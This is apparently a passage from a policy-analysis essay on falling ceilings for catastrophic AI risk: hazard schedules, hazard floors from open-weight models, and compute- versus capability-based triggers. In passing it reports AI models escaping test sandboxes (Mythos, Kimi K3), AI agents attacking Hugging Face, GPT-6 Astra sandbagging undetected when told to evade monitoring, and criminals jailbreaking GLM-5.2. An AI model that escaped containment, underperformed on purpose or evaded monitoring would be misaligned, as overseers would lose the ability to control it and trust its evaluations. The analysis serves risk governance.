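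The rating worsened even though Mythos 5.1 escaped the weakened sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, so the hazard itself may not have risen. An assessor who had certified the July models as safely under a ceiling would still have had to reconsider. Because the ratings are words, nobody can say whether the step from "very low" to "low" means a factor of two or of ten.

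The argument behind the rating also depends partly on the current limits of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which supports the argument less as models improve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, provided a relatively light outside check for METR. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

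The best available data on how fast the danger itself grows are on hacking. AISI's trends report found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling about every eight months. If unprotected hazard grew at that rate, protection would have to grow 3.1-fold a year to stay under a ceiling that falls by 10 percent a year. The pace has probably quickened since. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help, to solve a simulated attack that AISI had spent five months building. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

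In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz thinks alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He considers the absence of a disaster so far only modest evidence against this. His view is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits both the falling misbehaviour rates and the worse overall rating.

### Thorstad's objection

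All of these series cover months or a few years, while a convergent schedule requires the hazard to keep falling indefinitely. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect such a lasting decline. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a model by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski in which every century carries the same extinction risk and every century survived is equally valuable.

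If the risk is 20 percent a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, raises that to 4.1. If the risk is only 1 percent a century, the expectation is 99 centuries, and the same proportional cut raises it to 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases, because a world that survives this century soon faces the same danger again. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make reducing it more important, though people who believe the risk is high often conclude that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

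The conclusion changes if the risk is high now but soon drops to a low level and stays there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 percent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds two centuries to the average survival time, 20 times as much as before. The case that reducing today's risk matters enormously therefore depends on a lasting decline, which Thorstad argues its supporters have mostly assumed. The greatest risks come from new technology, which keeps advancing.

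His objection does not show that AI risk cannot fall. A regulator could also adopt a falling ceiling without believing in the time of perils, because the ceiling is a requirement rather than a prediction. But if the hazard does not fall by itself or through safety work, developers can comply only by giving up dangerous systems, which makes the ceiling in effect a ban on them.

One reply is that safety knowledge accumulates. A developer that finds a jailbreak can test every later model against it, as OpenAI does, so attackers have to find new ones. The 40-fold rise in the time needed to break safeguards fits this view. The decline in monitorability counts against it, because some of what developers have learned about catching misbehaviour depends on model features that are now disappearing.

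Another reply is that defences scale. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, and stronger models should be able to check more work for less money. But the same models also help attackers, and Davies describes attack and defence as evolving together. Defenders have an advantage where one organisation controls the system and can repair it, but they lose that advantage where anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards.

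The third reply is that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, the mechanism in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. Thorstad answers that this link to consumption does not hold for technological risk, but his objection is stronger for the very long run than for the next decade. OpenAI already monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute, so the leading companies are able and sometimes willing to spend on safety. But the two models that FAR.AI broke for under $300 show that other companies with comparable resources spend less, so wealth alone does not guarantee safety spending.

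Thorstad is right that a permanent decline remains unproved. The replies describe mechanisms that are visible in data from 2025 and 2026, and these make a decline over several years plausible for a developer that works hard at it. The replies give much weaker support for the later decades of a schedule, when the ceiling must keep falling after the easy improvements are gone.

### How failure rates fall in ordinary software

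Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how failure rates fall as programmers find and fix faults. Their reliability growth models differ mainly in how much each fix helps. The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 assumes a limited number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. The failure rate then falls by a constant percentage per unit of time, as in a geometric schedule, and the total number of failures is finite.

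The Musa–Okumoto model of 1984 assumes that early repairs help most, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Each repair cuts the remaining failure rate by the same percentage, but there are fewer chances to make repairs as failures become rarer. The failure rate therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, and the expected number of failures grows without limit, though very slowly.

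To apply this to AI, suppose that warning incidents start at a rate of ten a year and the hazard of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, and that the repair after each incident cuts both rates by about 10 percent. After t years, the hazard is about 1 percent divided by 1 + t. It halves in the first year, which is faster than any of the running example's schedules requires, and the chance of catastrophe over the first century is 4.5 percent. But the hazard exceeds the stepwise ceiling in year 25, the geometric one after about 36 years and the power-law one after 80, and catastrophe is certain over an infinite future.

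Whether the total is finite depends on whether the number of rare faults is limited. After t years, repairs have removed most faults that cause failures much more often than once every t years, and much rarer faults add little to the failure rate. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield used this in 1996 to show that N faults can produce a failure rate of at most N/(e·t), provided that programmers repair each fault when it first causes a failure and add no new ones. If N is finite, the rate eventually falls faster than 1/t, because each fault can cause only one failure. If there is always another, rarer way for a system to fail, the 1/t decline can continue forever.

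AI fits these models imperfectly. Developers must learn from lesser incidents, because nobody can repair a fault after it has caused human extinction, and repairs that prevent sandbox escapes may do little against whatever would cause a catastrophe. Developers also keep replacing their AI systems, and a new system can bring new faults. If a new system arrived every year and reset the hazard to 1 percent a year, the hazard would average 0.69 percent a year forever, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe each century. If each new system's starting hazard were instead 10 percent lower than the previous one's, even after allowing for its greater capability, the cumulative hazard over all time would be 0.069, within the running example's total of 0.10.

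## Do older, widely available AI systems set a floor under yearly risk?

A ceiling works only on systems that developers still control. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so people could keep misusing an old model after the newest ones have become safe. Yearly risk may therefore have a hazard floor, a level below which it does not fall whatever frontier developers do. If the floor were permanent, no convergent schedule could be met, because yearly hazards that never drop below some positive number have an infinite sum.

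### How a dangerous capability spreads

Training an AI system to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips improve and algorithms need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years and that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance halved every nine months. Together, these rates divide the cost by about 3.6 each year. If they held for today's largest models, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1.7 million in five years.

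Cheaper training also lets the biggest spenders build better models for the same money, so they usually stay ahead. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers and reach others later. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, speed up this spread because their users pay nothing for training.

In a simple model, the resulting yearly hazard is the number of capable actors, times the chance that each attempts a catastrophe that year, times the share of attempts that defences fail to stop. If 100,000 actors each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the hazard without defences would be 10 percent a year. Defences that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would reduce it to 0.01 percent a year.

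In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician Sotos uses a version of this model in which better defences reduce the number of capable actors. A civilisation's median survival time is then about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of actors and the yearly chance that each one ends it. He counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of releasing a civilisation-ending plague. With 2,755 actors, it would be 251 years.

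These figures show how sensitive the model is, but they are not forecasts. Sotos assumes a technique that nobody has yet described, and people who write genetics papers may not be able to make and deliver a weapon. The one-in-a-million chance is also an assumption. With a constant hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the median survival time is about 6,900 years, but if the number of actors grew by 1 percent a year, it would fall to about 425 years.

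### What a floor does to the schedule

A constant floor of 0.01 percent a year adds about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per century and a 63 percent chance over 10,000 years, even if developers reduce their own risk to zero. The table shows when each of the running example's ceilings falls below floors of different sizes.

| Hazard floor, per year | Geometric ceiling | Power-law ceiling | Stepwise ceiling | Time for the floor alone to use the total of 0.10 |
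|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Year 23 | Year 22 | Year 20 | 100 years |
| 0.01% | Year 46 | Year 90 | Year 35 | 1,000 years |
| 0.001% | Year 69 | Year 306 | Year 50 | 10,000 years |
| 0.0001% | Year 92 | Year 990 | Year 70 | 100,000 years |

The floor becomes a problem before the ceiling falls below it. If the ceiling covers all AI risk and the floor is 0.01 percent, the floor takes up half of the geometric ceiling by year 39. After year 46, the ceiling is below the floor, so developers would be in breach even if they switched off every system they own. If the actual hazard followed the ceiling down to the floor and then stayed there, the yearly risks would add up to the full 0.10 in year 56.

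How much a floor matters depends on the time horizon. Over the first century, a floor of 0.01 percent a year would use a tenth of the running example's total, far less than the early years of the schedule use. It would still be at least 87 times the natural extinction risk. A floor of 0.1 percent a year would use up the whole total within a century.

### How fast capabilities are spreading

The clearest evidence on how quickly AI capabilities spread to open models comes from tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole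 networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Other measurements give similar lags:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the lag on hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.
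- On general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap almost by a factor of two.

Even if the lag doubled, it would be only about a year, but a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models on offensive hacking. AISI warns that its own results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

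The price of a fixed capability is also falling. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. AISI used advertised prices, which may differ from what its runs cost. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, so an attacker may not need to rent computing power.

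New American rules restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres could lengthen the lag. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, may not release GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. A longer lag would only delay the floor unless defenders used the extra time to lower it.

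### Two cases: hacking and biology

Criminals already use open-weight models. Hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The number of capable hackers is therefore large and probably growing.

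It is less clear that older, widely available systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A country can usually recover from a cyberattack, so a million attacks might still add almost nothing to the floor. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an indirect route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. If this is right, the floor could rise over time even if the yearly number of attacks stayed constant. Loss of control could also happen without a human attacker. Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, and a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that escapes on someone else's computers.

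In biology, by contrast, far fewer people could produce an engineered pathogen, but one success might be enough for a catastrophe because the pathogen spreads by itself. AI may be removing part of the barrier to producing one. UK AISI reports that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Sotos counts only actors who could both make a weapon and deliver it.

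There is no comparable measurement of how quickly biological capabilities reach open-weight models. AISI says its comparison of open and closed models supports conclusions only about hacking. If biological skills spread about as fast as general ability, open models would lag closed ones by well under a year, but the number of people able to cause a catastrophe could still increase only slightly. The size of the floor depends mostly on that increase, which nobody has measured.

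### Can defences wear the floor down?

A published model's weights don't change, while the defences against it can keep improving, so the hazard from any one old model may shrink. If a hazard of 0.01 percent a year halved every decade, it would add only about 0.14 percent over all time, which a convergent schedule could easily accommodate.

Software offers the best evidence for this. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Defenders had the stronger model first, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare.

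The weak point is the delay before people install a fix, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without help. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 did the same with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Some organisations are also slow to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which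 can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and most hospitals have few.

Defence looks weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers so greatly that defenders with a much better model could not protect people from attackers with a worse one. A lead in capability helps only if defenders can turn it into vaccines, early detection or protective equipment and deliver these to billions of people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower existential risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

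As with protection at the frontier, defences must improve faster than the danger grows, which here means faster than the number of capable actors grows. This seems possible in software for a while, at least against a fixed set of old models, but much less likely in biology.

### Can restricting release prevent it?

The alternative is to stop dangerous capabilities from reaching so many people. Several Chinese developers have recently taken steps toward this. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. DeepSeek has published conditions for future releases, including limits on opening the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). China's commerce ministry has proposed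 banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

Restrictions matter most before a release because they cannot undo one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing dangerous skills before release balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method eliminates the risk.

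Restriction also works only if nearly every capable developer takes part. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model and each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 65 percent. As training becomes cheaper, the number of such developers would grow, perhaps to fifty. Restriction by a few leading companies would therefore probably give protection for years but not permanently.

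The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government limits on open models would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security. That is a reasonable view of most current uses, but it does not address the risk that a future model could make a pandemic much easier to cause. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build safer open models because it would otherwise leave the field to China. This could draw ordinary users away from riskier models, but an attacker would still choose whichever model is most useful.

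The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where defence is slow and a single successful attack could do irreversible harm. In hacking, a delay of several months can be enough to repair the most important software, and permanent secrecy is less realistic. The evidence doesn't show that restriction or delay can bring the floor under yearly risk to zero, nor does it show that the floor is permanent.

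### How a ceiling could account for the floor

A regulator could count only the risk that developers add in the current year and leave out older systems. Developers could then always comply, and the risk counted against them would have a finite total. But if a company published a model on 1 December that added 0.001 percent a year to the hazard, the regulator would count only one month of that risk, or about 0.00008 percent. From January the risk would count as background instead of the company's own, so the rule would reward developers for publishing models.

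Charging each release for its expected later spread would close that loophole. If defences reduced the added hazard by 10 percent a year, the lifetime charge for the same model would be 0.01 percent, or 120 times as much. If the hazard never declined, the charge would be infinite and the regulator would have to forbid the release. This is strict, but a hazard that never declines would eventually use up any finite total.

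The charge would be hard to calculate. A developer could argue that it should be charged for only four months of risk because a competitor would release an equally dangerous model four months later. If every developer made that argument, each would be charged little and nobody would be charged for the rest of the risk. Charging each developer in full is safer, even though it counts some of the risk twice. Closed models raise a similar problem because other companies can train on their outputs without permission, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has disrupted such efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

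Neither rule deals with models that are already public. For these, governments could set a separate declining target for society's defences, with its own share of the total. If the running example reserved 0.02 of its 0.10 for the floor, a floor that began at 0.1 percent a year would have to fall by 5 percent annually. The developers' ceiling, still starting at 1 percent, would then have to fall by 12.5 percent a year instead of 10. Governments would be responsible for meeting the defence target through faster software repairs, disease surveillance and vaccines.

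Governments are unlikely to punish themselves for missing a target, but they could tie the target to the rules for developers. Whenever the estimated floor was above the target, new releases would be allowed to add less to the floor until defences caught up.

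## Should the ceiling fall by date, by compute or by capability level?

All the schedules so far lower the ceiling by date. A regulator could instead lower it as AI advances, since developers need most of their protection because the danger is growing. The cuts could be tied to the computing power used to train AI systems, which auditors can count, or to the systems' capabilities, which track the danger more closely but are harder to measure. A date is the simplest trigger because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it doesn't reflect how fast AI is advancing.

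### A cut at every doubling

Suppose the ceiling starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 10 percent each time AI capability doubles. If capability doubles every year, the ceiling falls by 10 percent a year. If it doubles every four months, the ceiling is cut three times a year, which leaves 0.9³ = 72.9 percent of it, a fall of about 27 percent. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months. If the regulator used that measure, the ceiling would fall by about 15 percent a year.

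If unprotected hazard doubles along with capability, and capability doubles every four months, protection must grow 11-fold a year to meet a ceiling that falls 10 percent with each doubling. A ceiling that falls 10 percent a year requires 8.9-fold growth. The capability-based ceiling limits total risk to 0.033, compared with 0.10 under the date-based ceiling.

The problems come when progress is slow. The table shows the permitted chance that the catastrophe ever happens under three rules, each of which starts with a ceiling of 1 percent and lowers it by 10 percent at each step.

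| Pace of capability growth | Yearly ceiling, cut every year | Yearly ceiling, cut at every doubling | Fixed allowance for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 9.5% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every two years | 9.5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every year for ten years, then stops | 9.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

In the last row, the ceiling that falls only at doublings reaches 0.35 percent a year and stays there, because there are no more doublings. It permits the full 0.10 within another ten years, and it allows the chance of catastrophe to reach 34 percent by a century after progress stopped. Developers might keep making their systems safer, but the ceiling would not require it.

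Ceilings that fall with capability can have an infinite sum even if progress never stops. If capability grows in proportion to a power of elapsed time, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the sum is finite only if that power is above about 6.6.

The last column of the table avoids the problem by limiting hazard per doubling instead of per year. Developers may incur a cumulative hazard of 0.01 in achieving the first doubling, 0.009 in the second, and so on. The total is at most 0.10 however fast progress is, and less if progress stops. But if the allowance covers only the hazard of making each advance, nothing limits the hazard of operating existing systems.

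If the allowance for each doubling also covers operating the new system, developers have an incentive to hurry towards a more dangerous one. Suppose they have an allowance of 0.9 percent for a doubling and use 0.5 percent in achieving it. If operating the new system adds 0.5 percent a year, the remaining 0.4 percent lasts less than ten months. They must then withdraw the system or reach the next doubling to get a new allowance.

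### Time at each level and steps between levels

These problems come from the difference between state hazard, which builds up while a system exists, and step hazard, which builds up with each advance. Papers by Gan and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the pace of progress affects each hazard by adding up risk over levels of capability instead of over time.

If capability only rises, it passes each level once. The time spent crossing a small range of capability is the size of that range divided by the speed of progress. Replacing time in this way, and leaving out safety research for now, gives the cumulative hazard as

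H = ∫ h(F)/v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is the capability level, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, v(F) is the speed of progress there, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The first integral multiplies the state hazard at each level by the time spent there, so halving the speed doubles the integral. The second integral does not depend on speed.

For example, suppose AI goes through ten doublings, each with a step hazard of 0.3 percent, and operating the current system adds 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 at one doubling a year, 0.07 at one every two years, and 0.037 at one every four months. The step hazard contributes 0.03 in every case.

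A calendar ceiling suits state hazard because the limit keeps falling for as long as the systems exist, even if nobody improves them. An allowance per advance suits step hazard because a developer that makes no advance creates no step hazard.

A permanent halt is the safest option if all the danger comes from advances, but if the danger comes from having the technology, a halt leaves the world exposed to the same hazard every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would face the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

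### When slowing down raises total risk

Slower progress means more exposure at each capability level, so it reduces total risk only if something else, usually safety research, improves enough to compensate. By Gan's test, a short pause helps if m × A is greater than w, assuming the developer then resumes its original path. Here m is the rate at which research during the pause reduces later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current system's state hazard per month.

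At the start of Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause that keeps safety research at its usual share of compute avoids about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, because the current system becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. After month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff period, a pause increases total risk. That point comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability-research compute into safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

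If safety research achieves nothing and state hazard is above zero, slowing AI progress with a constant limit on research compute always raises total risk. Gan estimates that, if safety research achieves nothing, two of the AI Futures Project's proposals would also raise the chance of catastrophe. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would stretch the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months and raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Allowing only models at least 21 months old to assist with AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late, when state hazard is highest.

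A pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because chips accumulate during the wait. When development resumes, the developer passes through the later, more dangerous capability levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the wait but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe.

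This result assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it vary with a power of the speed, so crossing a range of technology twice as fast multiplies the total step hazard by 2^(power − 1). The total rises by 41 percent if the power is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if it is 0.5. They also show that faster progress can lower risk even when the power is somewhat above 1, if society responds with more safety spending, especially on measures that cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

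Nobody has measured this power for AI. If it is above 1, rapid catch-up after a pause is dangerous. The AI Futures Project has a related worry that an international agreement could leave so much compute unused that AI would advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. A ceiling should therefore stay in force when a pause ends, and an allowance for each advance should not grow because developers have waited.

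### Training compute as a clock

Several laws already use training compute to decide which models face stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets regulators classify a model based on capability tests. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the California and New York thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

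These thresholds trigger duties rather than limit risk, but they show how hard it is to keep a compute-based rule up to date. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

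There are arguments for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, which could overwhelm regulators. Raising the threshold would keep their attention on the leading developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports lowering it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, depending on the estimate. A ceiling on risk has to track the level of danger, so it requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

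Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a large difference to the schedule. If training compute quadruples every year and the ceiling falls by 10 percent per doubling, the ceiling falls by 19 percent a year. If the regulator also counts algorithmic progress, it falls by 31 percent a year at the lowest estimate of that progress and 57 percent at the highest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this adjusted measure "effective compute". It tracks danger more closely than raw compute does, but auditors can't read it off a company's records, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

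Some algorithmic gains may also grow with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a very large one. If many gains work this way, small training runs catch up more slowly than we would expect from measurements at the frontier, and a fixed compute threshold stays meaningful for longer.

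Even raw compute is hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that companies report their training compute accurately. A company could also avoid a threshold by splitting training into several parts or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stricter compute limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². If algorithms kept improving at the rates in *The Closing Window*, an unmonitored run could match a run at today's ban threshold after about 1.1 to 4.2 years, depending on the rate. The treaty would allow the thresholds to change and would also restrict research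 into better algorithms. Compute would be a much better guide to danger if that research stopped, but enforcing the agreement would then mean policing research as well as chips.

### Capability tests as a clock

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the Critical level for cybersecurity that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached. These work as milestones, but they are few and unevenly spaced. A ceiling tied to them would stay level for unknown periods and then drop sharply.

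The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use a finer measure to adjust its minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It would prefer a version that focuses on dangerous skills, particularly automating AI research, and includes private tests that companies can't train for.

A company could still keep its score low by training a model to underperform. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring.

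Tests can also become too easy. Once models solve every task in a benchmark, the score stops rising, and a ceiling tied to it stops falling even though AI is still advancing. The annual ceilings then add up to an infinite total, as they would if progress itself stopped. Regulators would need a steady supply of harder tests, and companies could dispute how each new test's scores compare with the old ones.

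The project proposes that models used in AI research be at least nine months old. This rule restricts companies more when AI moves faster, without requiring any test. If capability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 60 percent of the current capability. If it doubles every four months, the figure is 21 percent. Auditors need to check only the model's age and whether its work counts as AI research. The project notes that people who doubt that AI research will accelerate rapidly may accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

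### Limits tied to output in climate policy

Climate policy has faced a similar choice between fixed and indexed limits. A fixed cap limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of economic output. In 2002, for example, the US government set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of output by 18 percent over ten years. If the economy had grown by 30 percent in that time, the US could have met the goal exactly while its emissions rose by about 7 percent.

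The argument for an intensity target is that an unexpected boom does not make it much more expensive to meet. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what total emissions will be. Gan makes a related point about AI, drawing on Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of price and quantity regulation. A risk ceiling fixes the hazard, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas a fixed division of compute fixes the dates and lets the risk vary.

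An intensity target would be a poor model for catastrophic AI risk. If a regulator limited hazard per unit of computing power and cut the limit by 10 percent a year while compute quadrupled annually, the permitted total hazard would multiply by 3.6 each year, rising from 1 percent a year to 13 percent within two years. An index for AI has to lower the permitted total as activity grows, whereas an intensity target raises it.

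Limits on ratios can also encourage growth. Gan cites a 2009 paper by Holland and colleagues, who showed that intensity standards can lead producers to expand output, because extra clean output lowers the average. An AI company facing a limit on harm per task could similarly add many harmless tasks.

Compute shares have the same weakness. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, capability research falls from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute. If total compute keeps doubling every six months, capability research would regain its original amount of compute in about 16 months, or sooner if the company bought more chips.

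### Combining the clocks

A regulator could number the cuts in advance and make each take effect on a set date or at a set capability level, whichever came first. The fifth cut, for instance, would apply after five years or after capability had doubled five times. The ceiling would never be higher than under the calendar schedule, so the total could not exceed 0.10, however fast capability grew. If capability doubled every four months, the total would be 0.033. If it doubled nine times in three years and then stopped, the ceiling would drop to 0.39 percent by year 3 and stay there until the date set for the tenth cut, in year 10, and the total would be 0.082.

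This rule also limits the damage from bad tests. If companies hid their progress or the tests became too easy, the ceiling would still fall by date, and the total would be at most 0.10 instead of infinite.

The main drawback is that developers would face the fastest cuts when they were already struggling to keep up. They could ease the pressure by slowing down together, but each would have a weaker reason to slow down alone. If three equal companies share a ceiling, the one that triggers a cut bears only a third of it. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning a larger share of the cut to the company that reaches the milestone.

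Another option is to give state hazard and step hazard separate limits. Half of the running example's total could cover the operation of AI systems, with a ceiling that starts at 0.5 percent a year and falls by 10 percent every year. The other half could cover advances, with an allowance that starts at 0.5 percent for the first doubling of capability and falls by 10 percent with each later doubling. Each series adds up to 0.05. In the first year, developers could incur a hazard of 0.5 percent if they made no advance, 1 percent if capability doubled once, and 1.86 percent if it doubled three times. A minimum wait between advances, like the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, would limit how much of the allowance developers could use in a single year.

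Assessors would have to decide how much of the risk came from operating existing systems and how much from building new ones. Gan's scenario assumes an even split, and nobody has measured it. A wrong split would not break the overall limit as long as every risk counted against one half or the other, but developers could run out of allowance in one half while the other went unused. The earlier-of-two-triggers rule needs only one estimate of total risk, so it is probably the better choice until assessors can tell the two kinds of risk apart.

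## How soon does a falling ceiling drop below what anyone can measure?

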